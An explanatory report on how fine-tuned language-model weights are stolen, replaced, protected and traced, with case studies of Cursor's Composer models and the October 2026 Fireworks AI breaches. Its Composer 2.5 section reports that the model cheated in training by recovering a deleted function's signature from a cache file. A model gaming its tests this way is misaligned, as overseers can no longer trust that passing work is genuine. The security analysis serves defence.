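# Theft of fine-tuned language models: how weights are stolen or replaced, protected and traced

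## Fine-tuned models, their weights and the companies that host them

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a piece of text continues. Its architecture determines which calculations it performs and in what order. Its weights are the numbers used in those calculations, and a current model has billions of them. A training program sets the weights by adjusting them in small steps to improve the predictions. Once training ends, the weights are ordinary files. Many architectures are public, so anyone who has the weight files effectively has the model.

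Companies that want a specialised model usually start with a base model, a general model that another organisation has trained and often offers for free download. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data or tasks. Fine-tuning can use examples of good answers, or it can use rewards, where a person or a program scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The resulting model may be a company's main product, as with the coding models of the software firm Cursor.

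Most fine-tuned models run on another company's servers, where a thief can copy the weight files or an intruder can replace them. Copying leaves the original files in place, so the service keeps running and the owner may not notice. An owner who later finds a suspiciously similar model will have trouble proving theft, because a rival may have legitimately started from the same public base model.

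### Full weights and adapters

Fine-tuning can change every weight in the base model, which leaves the owner with a second set of files as large as the first. Each version of GPT-3 fine-tuned this way would take up 350 GB, since the model has 175 billion weights. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed a less demanding method, now standard, that freezes the base model and trains a small number of added weights. These are stored in a separate file, called an adapter, which works only with its base model.

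The method relies on the fact that a model keeps most of its weights in matrices, rectangular grids of numbers. Take one of them, W, with d rows and k columns. Full fine-tuning may alter all d × k entries. Hu and colleagues leave W alone and learn a correction:

W' = W + BA

Here W' is the matrix that the specialised model uses. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so their product BA has the same shape as W and the two add up entry by entry. The number r is the rank. It is small, and it sets the size of the adapter, since B and A together hold r × (d + k) numbers where W holds d × k. B starts out as all zeros, which means that training begins from exactly the behaviour of the base model. (In practice a constant also multiplies BA. It has no effect on the size.)

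Hu and colleagues guessed that such a small correction is enough because the change fine-tuning makes to a matrix is highly repetitive, so a few patterns account for most of it. On GPT-3, they found that a rank of one or two could suffice for matrices with a full rank of 12,288. Using rank 4 on two matrices per layer shrank the file for a specialised version from 350 GB to 35 MB.

A smaller model shows where the numbers come from. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion weights of 16 bits each, and 16 bits are two bytes, so the complete model fills about 16 GB. It has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024); the width is the number of values that represent each fragment of text inside the model. Suppose a company puts a rank-16 adapter on two matrices in every layer, the query and value matrices, which belong to the mechanism that relates each word to the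 words before it. The query matrix is 4,096 by 4,096. The value matrix is only 1,024 by 4,096, because the model splits its values into 8 groups of 128, a setting that appears in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025). The count then runs:

- query matrix: 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072
- value matrix: 16 × (1,024 + 4,096) = 81,920
- both, over 32 layers: 212,992 × 32 = 6,815,744

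That is about 6.8 million weights, or 14 MB. The same arithmetic gives the size of more generous adapters:

| Contents of the file | Weights | Size at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Complete model | 8 billion | 16 GB |
| Rank-16 adapter, query and value matrices | 6.8 million | 14 MB |
| Rank-16 adapter, all seven large matrices in each layer | 42 million | 84 MB |
| Rank-64 adapter, the same seven matrices | 168 million | 336 MB |

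The lower rows are probably closer to current practice. Thinking Machines, an AI company with a fine-tuning service, advises customers to adapt all the matrices, because adapters on the attention matrices alone do worse even with the same number of weights. The hosting company Fireworks AI lists 64 as the highest rank for adapters that customers upload. Even at that rank, the adapter is only about 2% of the whole model.

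A thief can download the 16 GB for free and needs to steal only the part that cost the owner money, which an ordinary internet connection can carry in seconds or minutes. Thinking Machines also reports that adapters match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning (training by reward) even at low ranks, so the product of a long and expensive training run may fit in a few dozen megabytes.

A stolen adapter is close to useless by itself if the maker of the base model keeps the weights private, because an adapter only adjusts one particular set of weights. Fireworks AI's *Deploying Trained Models* warns customers that the base model on its platform may differ from the public version, and that they should pair an adapter with the exact base it came from.

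An owner can also merge the adapter into the base by calculating W' once and saving the complete model. This hides very little, because anyone with the merged files and the public base can subtract one from the other and recover BA, apart from small rounding errors. In the worked example, the query and value matrices hold about 8% of the model's weights, and the other 92% stay identical to the public base. Two companies that independently followed this recipe would therefore own models that share 92% of their weights, and a naive comparison would make it look as if one had stolen the other's model.

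When an examiner compares fine-tuned models with their base models, fully fine-tuned models need separate treatment from those tuned with LoRA. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) broke down the weight matrices of both kinds of model into their main components and found very different structures. Similar test scores therefore don't imply similar weights, and an examiner can't assume that every fine-tuned model departs from its base in the same way.

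### A model's path through a host

Language models run on expensive graphics processors (GPUs), which many companies rent from a host along with the software for training and serving models. One such host, Fireworks AI, has more than 10,000 customers, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026), published after intruders got into its systems. Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offer comparable services, and their customer documentation is detailed enough to follow a model from the first upload to the last query.

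The customer begins by supplying training data. Fireworks AI's *Secure Training* describes a standard arrangement in which the host keeps the dataset in storage it manages, and the customer can delete it once the job is over. Customers with stricter requirements can leave the data in their own cloud storage, where Fireworks reads it in place, or send it in small batches that the host doesn't keep. AWS stores no training data after the job ends. Someone who copies the dataset doesn't have the model, but can use the data to fine-tune the same public base model and may get something close to it. Altering the dataset changes what the model learns.

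Hosts encrypt the files they store, so the files' security depends on who holds the key, which by default is the host. AWS says in *Encryption of custom models* that customers can't view or manage its default keys, or audit their use. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service encryption of data at rest* also describes Microsoft-managed keys as the default. Both companies offer customer-managed keys as well.

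Fireworks AI's *Customer-Managed Encryption Keys (CMEK)* describes a scheme in which the customer creates a master key in its own cloud account and allows Fireworks to request only encryption and decryption with it. Fireworks generates a separate data key for each dataset or checkpoint, encrypts the file with it, and has the data key encrypted with the master key. Fireworks stores the data key only in encrypted form. To read the file again, it must ask the customer's key service to decrypt the data key, and the service logs the request. If the customer withdraws permission, Fireworks loses access within about five minutes, when the last decrypted copies of the data keys expire.

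This protects well against someone who gets into only the storage system. It is much weaker against an intruder who has taken over the host's own identity, because that intruder can request decryption just as the host does. The customer would have a log of the requests and could cut them off if someone was monitoring it.

During training, the host saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights so far, so that a failed job can restart. A late checkpoint is nearly the finished model and should be protected as carefully. Fireworks AI keeps checkpoints for 30 days unless the customer asks for earlier deletion, but says this limit doesn't apply to exported models or backups. Encryption with a customer's key can protect stored checkpoints but not the running job, because the training data and weights are then in memory in readable form.

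Hosts differ in how they protect finished weights in storage. On AWS, customers can encrypt the final model with a key they manage and lock AWS out of it by revoking permission. Fireworks uses the customer's key only for the datasets and intermediate checkpoints of adapter training. It lists the same encryption for final weights as "coming soon", so customers can't yet use their own key to control access to the most valuable file. Customers can also download that file with a single command. This is sensible, since owners should be able to take their models elsewhere, but a thief may need only stolen account credentials with the right permissions to do the same.

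To run the model, the host loads it into GPU memory. Fireworks can merge the adapter into the base model when the service starts, which gives the full speed of the base model. It can also keep one copy of the base in memory and apply the adapter specified in each request, which is slower but lets many specialised models share the same GPUs. In both cases the host has to decrypt the weights first, because ordinary GPUs compute on unencrypted numbers, and an intruder with enough control over the machine could copy them from memory. The copy might not match the owner's file byte for byte, since Fireworks can round merged weights to 8 bits as it loads them.

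A model's weights could also be replaced during loading. Fireworks AI's command for loading an adapter has an option to replace one on a running service. Customers need this option for updates, but an intruder could use it just as well.

In the last stage, users send queries to the model. Each request carries an access credential, a secret string that identifies the account and is separate from the encryption keys, and the service returns text. By default, Fireworks holds prompts and answers only in volatile memory while it handles the request. The weights stay with the host at this stage, but an outsider with a credential can use the model and perhaps collect many of its answers.

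### Copying, replacement, stolen access and distillation

People use "model theft" for several acts that have different victims and different remedies.

Copying weights means transferring the files out of the owner's or host's systems, which security engineers call exfiltration. OWASP's *LLM10*, an entry in a well-known list of security risks for language-model software, gives the examples of an intruder exploiting a badly configured model repository and a disgruntled employee leaking a model. The thief can run the copy on private machines, where the owner can't see the queries or switch the model off, and can search it for weaknesses to use against the original. The theft may also expose training data, since AWS warns that fine-tuned models can reproduce some of it.

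Replacing weights is a form of sabotage. Users keep sending questions to what looks like the same service, but a model the attacker chose answers them. Adapters reduce the amount of data involved here too, because substituting 14 MB of weights can change the behaviour of a 16 GB model. Since nothing needs to leave the host, monitoring outgoing traffic would show nothing unusual. The owner needs a way to check that the weights in use are the ones it approved.

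An attacker who steals a credential can run models at the victim's expense, or sell the access, without copying the weights. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for such credentials and victims with fraudulent bills in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports charges that in some cases passed $100,000 in a single day, with victims in financial services, retail, technology and transportation. The owner can end this abuse by revoking the credential. But if the credential also permits downloads, the attacker can use it to steal the weights, and revoking it will not stop the use of copies already taken.

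Distillation is training one model on the answers of another. Developers routinely do it with their own models, and three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), call the technique legitimate in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...*. But in September 2026 they accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of having drawn billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models since at least late 2024, partly through proxy services that evade regional restrictions and terms of use. China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the accusations had no factual or legal basis, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Encrypting the weights and securing their storage protects against file theft but not distillation, which uses only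 the answers the service provides to its customers. The new model has its own weights, possibly in a different architecture, so comparing weight files may find no trace of the original. It is also an imperfect imitation, since OWASP notes that nobody can reproduce a language model completely from its answers. The agencies advise AI companies to look for abnormal patterns of use, to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, and to share information with one another. Abnormal use is hard to identify because a large business customer can generate much the same volume of traffic.

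## Cursor's Composer models and the value of a specialised model

Cursor makes a code editor in which AI agents write and repair software. Users can choose among models from several suppliers, and in October 2025 Cursor added its own, Composer 1. Willison (2025), in *Composer*, found no way to call it except through Cursor's software. Cursor has since published much about how it trained two later versions, Composer 2 (March 2026) and Composer 2.5 (May 2026). This material shows fairly clearly what a company adds to a public base model and what that addition is worth.

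### From a public base to a product

According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI offers for download. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them for each token, which keeps it affordable to run. Cursor chose it based partly on its running speed and partly on tests of coding knowledge, including how well it predicted Cursor's own code.

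The training then had two phases. In the first, continued pretraining, the model kept learning to predict text, now mostly code. To test whether this helped, the researchers gave three copies of a smaller model different amounts of continued pretraining and then the same reinforcement learning. The copies that predicted code better after pretraining also earned higher rewards in reinforcement learning.

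In the reinforcement learning phase, Composer 2 attempted each task several times in a simulated Cursor session, with the tools it would have in the real product. Cursor rewarded working code, but also coding style and clear communication, and it subtracted a penalty for effort:

penalty(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x is a weighted total of the tokens, tool calls and turns the model used, and k and q are constants that set the shape of the curve. The penalty for each extra unit of x is (1 + kx)^(−q), which shrinks as x grows. A wasted step is therefore penalised more on a quick job than in the middle of a long one, so the model learns to be brief when the task is easy.

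Composer 2.5 starts from the same Kimi K2.5 files. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before. For some of them, an agent removes a feature from a working program, the model has to rebuild it, and the program's existing tests check the result. The model sometimes cheated, once by recovering a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. Cursor also added a way to correct single mistakes in long sessions. Cursor inserts a hint where the model went wrong, records how the hint changes the model's probabilities, and trains the model to produce those probabilities without the hint.

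Customers also contribute to training. Cursor's product page, *Composer*, describes putting new versions into live use, treating users' reactions as the reward, and releasing improved versions several times a day. DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* notes that the company hasn't disclosed the training datasets.

Cursor says its own training accounts for 85% of the total compute behind Composer 2.5. For Composer 2, vice president Lee Robinson put the share at roughly three-quarters, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. If both figures are right, Cursor used about three times as much compute as went into the base model for Composer 2, and nearly six times as much for Composer 2.5. But the company had an interest in stressing its own contribution, and the amount of compute may not reflect how much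 the training improved the model.

Cursor trained all the model's weights rather than an adapter. During reinforcement learning, Fireworks AI ran the model while Cursor trained it elsewhere, so Fireworks AI's copy had to be kept up to date. After every training step, Cursor compressed the changes to a few gigabytes and uploaded them to shared cloud storage. Clusters in the US and Europe then downloaded them and rebuilt the current model. So the newest weights continually left Cursor's training cluster. Like an adapter, one set of changes is of little use without the version of the model it modifies.

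### How the base became known

Cursor's launch post for Composer 2 didn't mention Kimi. A developer called Fynn noticed that responses from Cursor's service contained an internal identifier referring to Kimi K2.5, and posted it on X. Moonshot then congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor was using the model through Fireworks "as part of an authorized commercial partnership" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). According to Particle.news, Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged the omission and promised to be clearer about the origin of future models.

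Kimi K2.5's licence lets anyone modify the model and sell the result. Unusually, it also requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2.5" prominently in its interface. Cursor was very probably above the revenue limit, but its agreement with Moonshot may have replaced this requirement.

A leftover label identified the base model, so nobody had to examine the weights. A thief would presumably remove such labels, and this one identified only the public base model.

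### Quality, price and independence

Cursor's main yardstick is CursorBench, a private set of tasks from its own engineers' sessions. The requests are short and vague, with a median of 390 characters, and the solutions are long, with a median of 181 changed lines against 7 to 10 in two common public tests. Early in July 2026, Cursor listed these results for version 3.1, among others (the words after the general models' names are effort settings):

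| Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, Max | 64.8% | $11.02 |
| GPT-5.5, Extra High | 64.3% | $4.37 |
| Composer 2.5 | 63.2% | $0.55 |
| GPT-5.5, Medium | 59.2% | $2.22 |
| Composer 2 | 52.2% | $0.56 |
| Kimi K2.5 (the base) | 31.9% | $0.87 |

Cursor's training roughly doubled the base model's score. Composer 2.5 came within two points of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 at a twentieth of the cost. The 11-point difference between the two Composer models also comes from Cursor's work, since both start from the same base model.

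The costs need careful reading because Cursor calculates them from list prices and sets Composer's price itself. Composer 2.5 used more tokens and steps per task than Kimi K2.5, so its lower cost must come from a lower price per token, which a company can hold down to win customers.

Outside testing broadly agrees with Cursor about Composer 2.5. Artificial Analysis (2026), which benchmarks AI models, found in May that general models at medium effort cost $1.24 to $2.21 per task. At higher settings, general models scored 3 or 4 points more than Composer 2.5 but cost $4.10 to $4.82. The firm also found that Composer 2.5 improved very unevenly on Composer 2, with its score rising from 12% to 47% on one set of hard software problems but by only 2 and 3 points on two other tests.

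The gain over the base looks much smaller on one public test. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of bug-fixing tasks in several programming languages, Composer 2 scored 73.7%. The base, Kimi K2.5, scored 65.1% when the Cursor Research Team ran it in Cursor's software, but its maker had reported 73.0%. So part of what the training added is probably skill with Cursor's own tools and instructions. That skill is valuable to Cursor's customers but worth less to someone who runs the files in other software.

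CursorBench may also overstate the performance of Cursor's models, because the company writes the tasks, chooses the scoring and trains on similar work. On the page for version 3.2, Cursor disclosed that some data had ended up in training, apparently for a later model, Grok 4.5. The effect on the score is unclear.

Having its own model also gave Cursor some protection from its suppliers. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop providing models to Cursor on 12 November, because it wasn't confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. According to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026), OpenAI models remained available past that date, with no new deadline announced. Moonshot can't similarly cut off access to a model whose weights are already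 public, although Cursor still needed someone's GPUs to run it.

### How long the lead lasted

Sceptics argue that specialised models are poor assets because better general models keep arriving. Composer's record bears this out to a large extent.

Composer 2 appeared in March 2026. By early July, Moonshot's own Kimi K2.6 scored 47.6% on Cursor's benchmark, which closed about three-quarters of Cursor's lead over Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.7 Code, at 52.7%, closed all of it. Cursor still had a price advantage, since both Kimi models cost users more than twice as much per task as Composer 2. But it had little reason to keep selling the older model, and on 8 July it removed Composer 2 from its documentation, as Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026) recorded.

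Anthropic's Fable 5 had passed Composer 2.5 in quality by early July, scoring 72.9%, but it cost $18.02 per task. By late October, five months after Composer 2.5 went on sale, its price advantage had gone too. On CursorBench 4.0, which has new and longer tasks, Cursor reported 27.7% for Composer 2.5 at $0.68 per task, placing it 69th of 77 entries. Ten entries were both better and cheaper, including the lowest setting of Haiku 5.5, a small general model from Anthropic, which scored 30.9% at $0.08 per task.

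Newer rivals explain only part of the decline. On version 3.1 of the test, Composer 2.5 beat Anthropic's Sonnet 5 at every effort setting, but on version 4.0 Sonnet 5 scored higher at its three top settings, with 30.8% to 34.1%. If neither model changed, the new tasks must have caused the reversal. Composer 2.5's performance seems to depend more than Sonnet 5's on getting the kind of work it was trained for, so a specialised model can fall behind just because its users start asking for something else.

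An older example comes from medicine. In May 2023, Singhal and colleagues at Google reported that Med-PaLM 2, a model they had fine-tuned for medical questions, correctly answered 86.5% of the questions in MedQA, which are modelled on the US medical licensing exam. About six months later, in November, Nori and colleagues at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, reported 90.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4. They did no medical fine-tuning and instead used elaborate prompts, with worked examples and several attempts at each question. But exam questions test knowledge from published textbooks, which a general model can also learn from. A model trained on a hospital's private records, and used for work that depends on them, should be harder to overtake.

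Coding is probably close to the worst field in which to own a specialised model, because every large AI company is competing to improve at it.

Cursor has moved away from public base models. Its next model was Grok 4.5, which it trained jointly with SpaceXAI, the AI arm of SpaceX, and added to its documentation in July. The training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data that record developers working with agents, according to Cursor's *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt*. Moon (2026) reported in *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* that SpaceX paid $60 billion for the company. That price covered the whole business, including its customers, staff and data, so it doesn't show what the Composer weights are worth. The product was renamed Grok Build on 30 November, according to Bonifacic (2026) in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*. Grok Build still offers Composer 2.5 as a budget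 option, at $0.50 per million input tokens against $2 to $4 for Grok 4.5.

### What a thief gets with the files

Someone who copied Composer 2.5's weights could use the model or fine-tune it further without paying for the training that produced it. At 8 bits per weight, the files take up about a terabyte, so the thief would need a lot of storage and several expensive GPUs, but running a finished model still costs far less than making one.

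The thief would not get the private data, apart from any fragments the model reproduces. The thief would also lack the tasks, grading tests and user reactions used to produce rewards. In law or medicine, where no program can check an answer, rewards usually depend on the judgement of paid experts, which may be the most expensive part of the project. The thief would not have Cursor's private benchmark either, and without a similar one would struggle to tell whether a change had improved the model at real work.

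Cursor's technical report describes the learning algorithm, the number formats and some methods that failed, but Cursor did not publish its datasets. This suggests that it considers its data harder for a rival to replace than its training skill.

A stolen model is therefore worth most in the weeks after release, and the thief can't easily make its successor. A copy may still be enough for a criminal who wants to sell a cheap coding service, or for a small competitor that can't afford a large training run. A rival laboratory with its own base model and GPUs would probably prefer Cursor's data. That data went into Grok 4.5 and remained useful there while the Composer weights were losing their lead. The theft of Cursor session data in the Fireworks breaches of October 2026 could therefore matter for longer than a copy of the model would.

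## The Fireworks AI breaches of October 2026

In October 2026, intruders twice broke into the systems of Fireworks AI, which hosted Composer for Cursor. Hosts are attractive targets because many companies keep models and data with them. Fireworks, whose customers include the legal software firm Harvey and the workspace company Notion, was valued at $17.5 billion in July, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

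### The two intrusions

On 6 October, Fireworks found that someone was misusing its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reconstructs the incident from the statements of the companies involved. The intruder had read environment variables from evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts. An evaluation job tests a model, and environment variables are settings that a program can read while it runs. Customers had stored API keys and access tokens in these settings, presumably so their tests could call other services. A thief can use such a key wherever it is valid, including outside Fireworks.

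Fireworks published its first bulletin on 9 October. The company said it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or inference traffic (the prompts and answers that pass through a running model).

The second intrusion began with a security breach on 23 October at a third-party cloud provider where Fireworks kept research and development machines. The next day an intruder used that breach to reach the Fireworks machines and run a program there, which led to further losses of customer data. Development machines often have looser controls than the systems that serve customers, but these evidently held customer data or could reach it. Claims Journal cites a person familiar with the matter who put the breach at tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. According to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), Fireworks detected the intrusion the day it happened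 and saw no successful access to its customer-facing systems after 25 October.

On 9 November, Fireworks published a much longer list of what the intruders had accessed. By then it had hired Unit 42, the investigations team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, and had notified law enforcement. The intruders had accessed billing addresses, invoices, account balances and usage records, but not payment card numbers, which Fireworks doesn't store. They had also accessed the names, descriptions and creation dates of customers' files and models, information that would help a thief decide which files to take.

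A limited set of accounts also lost "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". Fireworks found no effect on its Inference, Training SDK and Nexus products, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026).

### A month between the bulletins

Fireworks' first bulletin said its customers' models were unaffected, and its second admitted their loss. Whether the second contradicts the first depends on which intruder reached the models, and press accounts differ. Claims Journal attributes the loss of secrets, datasets and incomplete models to the early October breach. Greig mentions datasets and other AI-related data only after describing the events of 24 October, and 杨 reports that the second intrusion caused the wider leak. If the models were stolen in the second intrusion, the first bulletin may have been correct when Fireworks published it.

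The first reading seems somewhat more likely, because Claims Journal explicitly ties the loss to the investigation of the early breach. In that case, up to 34 days passed between the discovery of the intruder and the public report that models were involved. If the models were stolen on 24 October, the gap was 16 days. Both figures are upper limits on the time it took to detect the copying, since Fireworks may have known and told the affected customers before it told the public.

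Either delay is understandable, because a host's own software routinely reads weight files when a service starts, restarts or moves to other machines, and an intruder with valid credentials produces similar log entries. To find the copying afterwards, investigators have to establish which credential read which file, from where, and whether the data then left the network. That is possible only if the host recorded those details and the intruder didn't tamper with the records. Fireworks strengthened its logging after the breaches, which may mean that the investigators had less information than they wanted.

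Fireworks' assessment of how the breach affected Notion changed within a week. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) says that Fireworks told the company on 2 November about the theft of a small dataset, which turned out to contain only synthetic test data. On 6 November, Fireworks said that the intruders might also have reached customer data. Two days later it confirmed which dataset they had accessed, and Notion found customers' chat transcripts in it.

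If a host says three days after discovering an intruder that it has no evidence of access to models, this should therefore give the models' owners little reassurance, because reading the logs takes longer than that. A month's delay also matters because models are replaced so quickly. Cursor released Composer 2.5 only two months after Composer 2, so a thief with a month's head start could have used a stolen copy of Composer 2 for half the time that it was Cursor's newest model.

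### What "incomplete models" could mean

Fireworks' published wording doesn't settle what "incomplete" means. There are two plausible readings, and they have very different consequences for the owners.

The word could refer to partial files. Developers usually split a large model across many files, each holding some of its layers, so an interrupted copy could leave a thief with only some of the files. A language model needs all its layers to work, but if the owner started from a public base model, the thief could replace the missing layers with the corresponding ones from the base. The resulting model would run, though probably less well than the owner's. Adapters are less likely to be split, since an adapter often fits in one small file.

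The word could also refer to partly trained models. A checkpoint saved halfway through a job is a complete set of weights and runs normally. A late checkpoint would be worth nearly as much as the finished model, while one from the first hour would be little better than the public base model.

The evidence is too thin to choose between the two readings. 杨 uses a Chinese word that means "unfinished", but the word is a translation and may only reflect the translator's guess. The same article describes the stolen datasets as fragments, which would fit an interrupted copy. But Fireworks responded by moving some of its training jobs to an isolated environment with additional storage protection, which suggests that it was worried about the systems where checkpoints are kept.

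It is also unclear whether any model left Fireworks' systems in a usable form. David writes that the attacker "reached" the incomplete weights, which could mean copying them or only having access to them. Greig writes that the criminals stole "AI-specific data", which might mean datasets, weights or both.

Fireworks also hasn't said publicly whose models they were. A spokesperson named Notion and Cursor among the customers it was working with, along with "others". Notion used Fireworks to sort conversations by topic or type and to run models with public weights, so it may have had no private model there. Nothing published shows that anyone took Cursor's Composer, though it is the obvious candidate because Fireworks ran it. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* lists what the attacker did and didn't reach, and neither list mentions model weights.

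The storage that the attacker opened held records of coding sessions, and Cursor describes it as storage for "historical offline analysis". That doesn't sound like the shared cloud storage through which Cursor sent live weight updates while it trained Composer 2, so Cursor's earlier arrangement with Fireworks seems to be weak evidence that Composer was involved.

The owners of the affected models may also have trouble proving that a suspect model was stolen from them. If a thief took an unfinished checkpoint, the suspect model should resemble that checkpoint more closely than it resembles the version the owner eventually released, but the owner would need the checkpoint to make the comparison. Fireworks normally deletes checkpoints after 30 days, and its public update came 34 days after it discovered the first intrusion. An owner who learned of the loss only then, and had kept no copies,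 might have to rely on any copy left in Fireworks' backups.

### From Fireworks into Cursor's systems

Cursor suffered the most complicated consequences. They began with an access key it had issued to Fireworks for a data store the two companies shared. An attacker obtained the key from Fireworks and copied data from the store. Cursor doesn't say which of the two intrusions exposed the key.

The store contained records of what users and coding agents did during sessions, mostly in 2025. Cursor was permitted to train its models on these records because the users had left its Privacy Mode off. A large collection of such records would be valuable to a rival, but Cursor says this one covered fewer than 0.05% of the users who weren't in Privacy Mode. A rival could learn from it what kinds of records Cursor kept, but it probably held too little data to train a competitive model.

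A few credentials in the records led to further damage. Developers sometimes paste passwords and API keys into a coding session, or an agent reads them from a configuration file. Cursor had removed most of these but missed some. Cursor says fewer than 0.01% of customers had API credentials exposed. Starting from those credentials, the attacker got into several online services that Cursor's staff used and found archived source code, customer support emails, summaries of some coding conversations, and more credentials that users had sent to the support team.

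On 29 October, the attacker used a stolen credential to replace Cursor's copies of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with altered ones. Cursor gets extensions from a public collection called Open VSX and keeps copies on its own servers to deliver them faster. The attacker changed only Cursor's copies, so anyone who checked Open VSX would have found nothing wrong. The altered versions were available for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received them. Cursor warned that uninstalling the extension might not be enough to clean an affected computer.

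Cursor says its own monitoring detected the activity. Cursor last saw the attacker on 1 November, when it blocked an attempt. The main Cursor application and its official updates were unaffected because Cursor ships them from a separate system that the attacker never entered.

A single key that a customer had given its host led, in several steps, to malicious software being offered to the customer's users. The shared store was read-only, so the attacker couldn't change anything in it, but this didn't help because the files contained more keys.

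### Notion and Uber

The transcripts taken from Notion came from Insights, a feature that helps customers understand how their staff use AI. The theft affected fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces. Notion says the vast majority of these transcripts had no label showing the author or the workspace, though people may have typed identifying details or passwords into the chats. Notion disconnected its systems from Fireworks on 3 November and deleted its data there the next day, before it knew customer data was involved.

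The attacker used valid Fireworks credentials to read driving licence data from a cloud environment that Uber had set up for Fireworks, and Uber's alerts never went off, according to David. This happened on 7 October, a day after Fireworks had discovered the misuse of its credentials and begun to contain it. Uber heard about it on 9 October and cut the connection. Containing an intruder inside a host evidently doesn't stop the use of credentials that work on other systems, which the host or the customer has to cancel one by one.

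The number of known victims rose sharply as more information came out. *Uber driver licence data stolen via Fireworks AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that state filings had accounted for nearly 7,900 people by 15 November. Two days later, *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* (Lilly, 2026) gave a total of more than 149,000.

Also on 17 November, a former Uber driver filed a proposed class action against Fireworks in a federal court in California. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Sued Over Uber Driver Data Breach* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges Fireworks was responsible for controlling access to the storage and failed to protect it properly. The court has not yet tested these allegations. The case concerns personal data, so it may never establish what happened to the models, although it could still bring out evidence about the intrusions.

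All three companies trace their losses to Fireworks, and the events happened within a few weeks of each other. But as David points out, no one has publicly confirmed that a single intrusion caused them all. Different criminals could have used different keys, or one group could have sold keys to another.

### Stealing access to resell it

Fireworks attributes the early October attack to a financially motivated group that sells stolen access to language models. This business is called LLMjacking, after cryptojacking, in which criminals mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. The group obtains a company's credentials for an AI service and connects them to a gateway, a relay that forwards requests from many paying users. The users pay the group for cheap access, and the AI service bills the company for their requests.

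The sums can grow quickly because a language model service usually accepts many requests at once. Greig reports that investigators at Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant saw totals of up to $1 million at some organisations before the access was cut off. The worst cases ran to more than $100,000 a day, a rate that reaches $1 million in less than ten days. The investigators handled cases in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region during 2026. They also found that the trade was becoming more specialised, with some groups breaking in and others reselling the access. Such a division of labour could explain why the keys taken from Fireworks were used for such different purposes at Cursor and Uber.

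The attribution comes from Fireworks, and Bot Mutiny notes that it could not verify the claim. Fireworks has some interest in this explanation, since customers will worry less about a gang that wants free computing time than about one that wants their models. The attribution is also incomplete, because Fireworks gave no information about who was behind the latest incident, according to Claims Journal.

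If the attribution is right, the attackers probably wanted working credentials more than the weights. Someone who sells access can use a stolen credential to run models on GPUs the victim pays for. To run stolen weights, they would have to rent GPUs or hijack someone else's.

Such a thief may still take weights along with other files. The credentials that open an account's secrets may also open its stored files, which take little effort to copy. An adapter of 14 to 336 MB would hardly stand out among tens of thousands of other files. A criminal in a hurry has reason to copy everything within reach and look for buyers later. Even a thief who doesn't recognize the files can pass them on to someone who does. An owner therefore can't assume that a model is safe just because the intruder came for something else.

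### Remedies

Fireworks and its customers have made many changes since the breaches. 杨 gives the fullest list of Fireworks' measures, and Cursor and Notion have described their own. The table groups the measures by the stage of the attack they address.

| Stage of the attack | Measures |
|---|---|
| Use of stolen internal credentials | Fireworks revoked and replaced credentials, removed excess permissions and blocked the creation of unauthorised credentials |
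| Movement between systems | Fireworks closed off network routes, isolated affected systems and moved some training jobs to a protected environment |
| Copying of stored files | Fireworks tightened access to storage and suspended self-service transfers of datasets for batch jobs and training |
| Activity that nobody notices | Fireworks strengthened its logs and now monitors its systems around the clock |
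| Use of keys that open customers' systems | Uber cut its data connections; Cursor cancelled its key and limited, where possible, the networks from which such credentials work |
| Search for credentials in stolen data | Cursor replaced the credentials in its internal systems and now scans its code and other internal data for exposed ones |
| Further theft from the host | Notion deleted its data; Cursor and Notion stopped running models at Fireworks |

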